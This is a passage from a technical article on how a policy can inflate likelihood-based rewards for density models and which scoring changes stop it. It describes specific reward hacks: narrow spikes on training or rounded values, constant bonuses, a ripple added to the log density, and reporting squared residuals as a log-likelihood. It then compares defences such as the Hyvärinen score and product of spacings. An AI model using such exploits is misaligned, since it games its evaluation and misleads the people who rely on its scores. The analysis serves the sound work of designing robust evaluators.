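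They prove that this estimate converges to the true centre unusually fast. Its error multiplied by *n*^β goes to zero for every β below 1/(1 + α). With α = −½, the error shrinks at nearly the rate 1/*n*², so going from 100 to 10,000 observations reduces it by a factor of almost 10,000. The error of an ordinary average would fall by a factor of 10. The infinite peak, which makes the usual method fail, helps here because so many observations fall very close to it.

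Nitithumbundit and Chan (2016), in *Maximum leave-one-out likelihood estimation for location parameter of unbounded densities*, simulated 20,000 samples for each of many settings. For the sharpest peaks, the error shrank at about the rate 1/(1 + α). They also found slower rates for much flatter peaks, where the density is finite. The theorem assumes an infinite peak, so these slower rates don't contradict it, although Nitithumbundit and Chan say they do.

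Dropping one factor would not protect a reward from a policy that writes many spikes. If the policy places five spikes on five observations, four still count toward the reward.

### A smooth estimate that sets the weights

The pseudo-likelihood of Lember and colleagues protects mixtures from unbounded likelihoods without withholding any data. The fitter proposes only the centres and widths of the curves. The method then chooses the weights that minimise the squared difference between the mixture and a separate density estimate, usually a kernel estimate.

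The weight *v* of a curve with width σ then satisfies

*v*/σ ≤ 2√π *M* + 2√2/σ₀

where *M* is the highest point of the separate estimate and σ₀ is the width of the broadest curve with any weight. With *M* = 0.4 and σ₀ = 1, the right-hand side is about 4.2. A spike of width 0.001 can therefore have a weight of at most 0.0042, and it adds at most 1.7 to the density at its centre. With a weight of one half, it would add 199.

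In October 2025, Lember and colleagues proved that the method is strongly consistent. If the separate estimate converges to the true density and its height stays bounded, the estimated centres, widths and weights converge to their true values with probability 1. The proof needs no lower limit or penalty on the widths. In earlier simulations, the method usually did better than fitting the whole mixture by squared difference, and in some cases better than the EM algorithm.

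The evaluator would have to keep the number of curves below the number of distinct observations, as with Hathaway's limit on the ratio of spreads. Otherwise σ₀ could go to zero and the bound would disappear.

### When values repeat

Leaving out an observation doesn't keep the score bounded if an identical one remains. If each of the five values occurred twice, every left-out observation would still have a curve centred exactly on it, and the leave-one-out score would rise by 23 nats with every tenfold cut in the bandwidth.

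Statisticians have known of this weakness for decades. *One-Sided Cross-Validation for Nonsmooth Density Functions* (2017) cites work from 1986 and 1991 on a related method, least-squares cross-validation, which gives useless bandwidths when the data contain many ties. In *A cross-validation method for data with ties in kernel density estimation* (2006), Żychaluk and Patil propose a version for tied data and prove that it matches the standard method in large samples.

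A mixture is easier to exploit than a kernel estimate because one broad curve can cover all the values that don't repeat. Suppose a rain gauge reads exactly 0 on half of all days. A model can put half its weight on a spike at 0 and the other half on a broad curve for the wet days. Every tenfold narrowing of the spike raises the average score on new days by 1.15 nats, so the score can rise without limit.

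This model is right about the dry days. The problem is the log density, which keeps rewarding extra precision about a value the gauge can only record as 0. With interval probabilities, a dry day scores log ½, or −0.69, however narrow the spike is.

If the data are known to be rounded to 0.1, a policy can raise its score without favouring any single value. It can put a spike on every multiple of 0.1 and weight the spikes according to an ordinary bell curve. With spikes of width 0.001, each new observation scores 3.7 nats more than under the bell curve itself. The spikes don't depend on the sample, so no amount of fresh data reveals the problem. Adding noise to the data before scoring removes the gain.

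### Why new data don't remove a bonus

A constant bonus raises the score on new data as much as on training data. For example, a program that adds together two copies of the same bell curve, which the safe language of Karwowski and colleagues forbids, gains 0.69 nats on every observation.

The subtraction in the Stan experiment cancels a bonus that a program adds once, but it would not cancel this one, which is added for every data point. With eight training points, the 0.69-nat bonus is counted nine times in the score that includes the test point and eight times in the score that doesn't, so the subtraction leaves a gain of 0.69 nats. A score that ignores constants would remove both kinds of bonus.

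### The Hyvärinen score

In 2005, Aapo Hyvärinen introduced score matching, a way to fit models whose normalising constant is hard to compute. It uses only the slope and curvature of the log density. If ℓ(*y*) is the logarithm of the model's reported density, the Hyvärinen score, written here so that higher is better, is

−2ℓ″(*y*) − ℓ′(*y*)²

Adding a constant to ℓ changes neither derivative, so it doesn't change the score.

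To see why honest models do best, let *m* be the log of the true density and average the score over data from that density. Integration by parts turns the average of −2ℓ″ into the average of 2*m*′ℓ′, provided that the true density is smooth and fades to zero quickly enough at the ends. The expected score is then

average of *m*′² − average of (*m*′ − ℓ′)²

The first term is the same for every model. The second is zero only when the model's log density has the same slope as the true one wherever data occur. If the data cover one connected range, the two densities can then differ only by a constant factor.

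For a bell curve with centre μ and standard deviation σ, the score is 2/σ² − (*y* − μ)²/σ⁴. For independent observations the scores add up, which gives these totals for the five:

| Program | Log score | Hyvärinen score |
|---|---|---|
| Best single bell curve | −7.5 | 4.3 |
| The same, plus a bonus of 20 nats | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Sum of squared residuals around 0.4 | 5.8 | −43.2 |
| Broad curve plus a spike of width 0.01 | −6.6 | About 19,800 |
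| Broad curve plus a spike of width 0.001 | −4.3 | About 2 million |

The bonus has no effect. The third program uses the exploit from the Stan run, reporting the sum of squared residuals as its log-likelihood. Its log density curves upwards, so each observation scores −4 − 4(*y* − 0.4)², which is always negative and falls further as the predictions get worse. With a fixed coefficient and residuals as large as those in the Stan run, the score would be about −7,400 per test point.

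The spike is a much bigger problem under the Hyvärinen score than under the log score. Its Hyvärinen score grows like 2/*s*², where *s* is the spike's width, so making the spike ten times narrower multiplies the reward by 100 but adds only 2.3 nats to the log score.

Rounded data are also more dangerous under this score. Suppose a program adds the ripple 0.01 × cos(20π*y*) to the log density it would honestly report. The ripple changes the density by at most 1%, but it adds 79 to the score at every multiple of 0.1, where it peaks. Honestly reporting a standard bell curve earns an average score of 1. Adding noise to the data prevents this, but the noise's density should fade smoothly to zero. Uniform noise has sharp edges, where the integration by parts fails and a program can again gain without limit.

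The Hyvärinen score can also miss large errors in the weights a model gives to well-separated groups. Suppose half the data lie near −10 and half near 10, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A model that gives the groups weights of 99% and 1% has almost exactly the same Hyvärinen score as one with equal weights, because the weights barely affect the slope of the log density near either group. The two models' log scores differ by 1.6 nats per observation. The Hyvärinen score also needs derivatives, so in this form it can't be applied to discrete data such as coin flips or words.

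### Scoring the gaps

Maximum product of spacings, which statisticians developed in the 1980s, scores the gaps between observations instead of the observations themselves. It sorts the data, computes the model's probability for each gap (including the two open ends), and adds up the logarithms. The probabilities sum to 1, so the score is highest when all the gaps are equally probable. For five observations, that maximum is 6 × log(1/6), or −10.8. The best single bell curve from before scores −11.4, so even a policy with access to all the data could gain only 0.7 nats. The half-weight spike on 0.5 scores −14.0 at any very small width, because narrowing it moves no probability from one gap to another. However, repeated values create a gap with probability zero, and the method works only for data that can be ordered.

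### Which change stops which failure

In the first column of results, the policy puts a spike at a training value that never recurs, and in the second, it puts spikes at values that also appear in new data. The pseudo-likelihood row assumes that the evaluator fixes the number of curves.

| Change to the score | Spike on a copied value | Spikes on recurring values | Constant bonus | Squared residuals |
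|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval probabilities, or noise of the same width | Limits the gain | Stops them | No effect | No effect |
| Unseen data | Stops it | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Unseen data with interval probabilities or noise | Stops it | Stops them | No effect | No effect |
| Pseudo-likelihood | Limits the gain | No guarantee | Policy can't add one | Policy can't add them |
| Hyvärinen score | Makes it worse | Makes them worse | Stops it | Stops them |
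| Product of spacings | Limits the gain | Breaks down on ties | Stops it if the evaluator rescales the total to 1 | Can't be scored, because the total is infinite |
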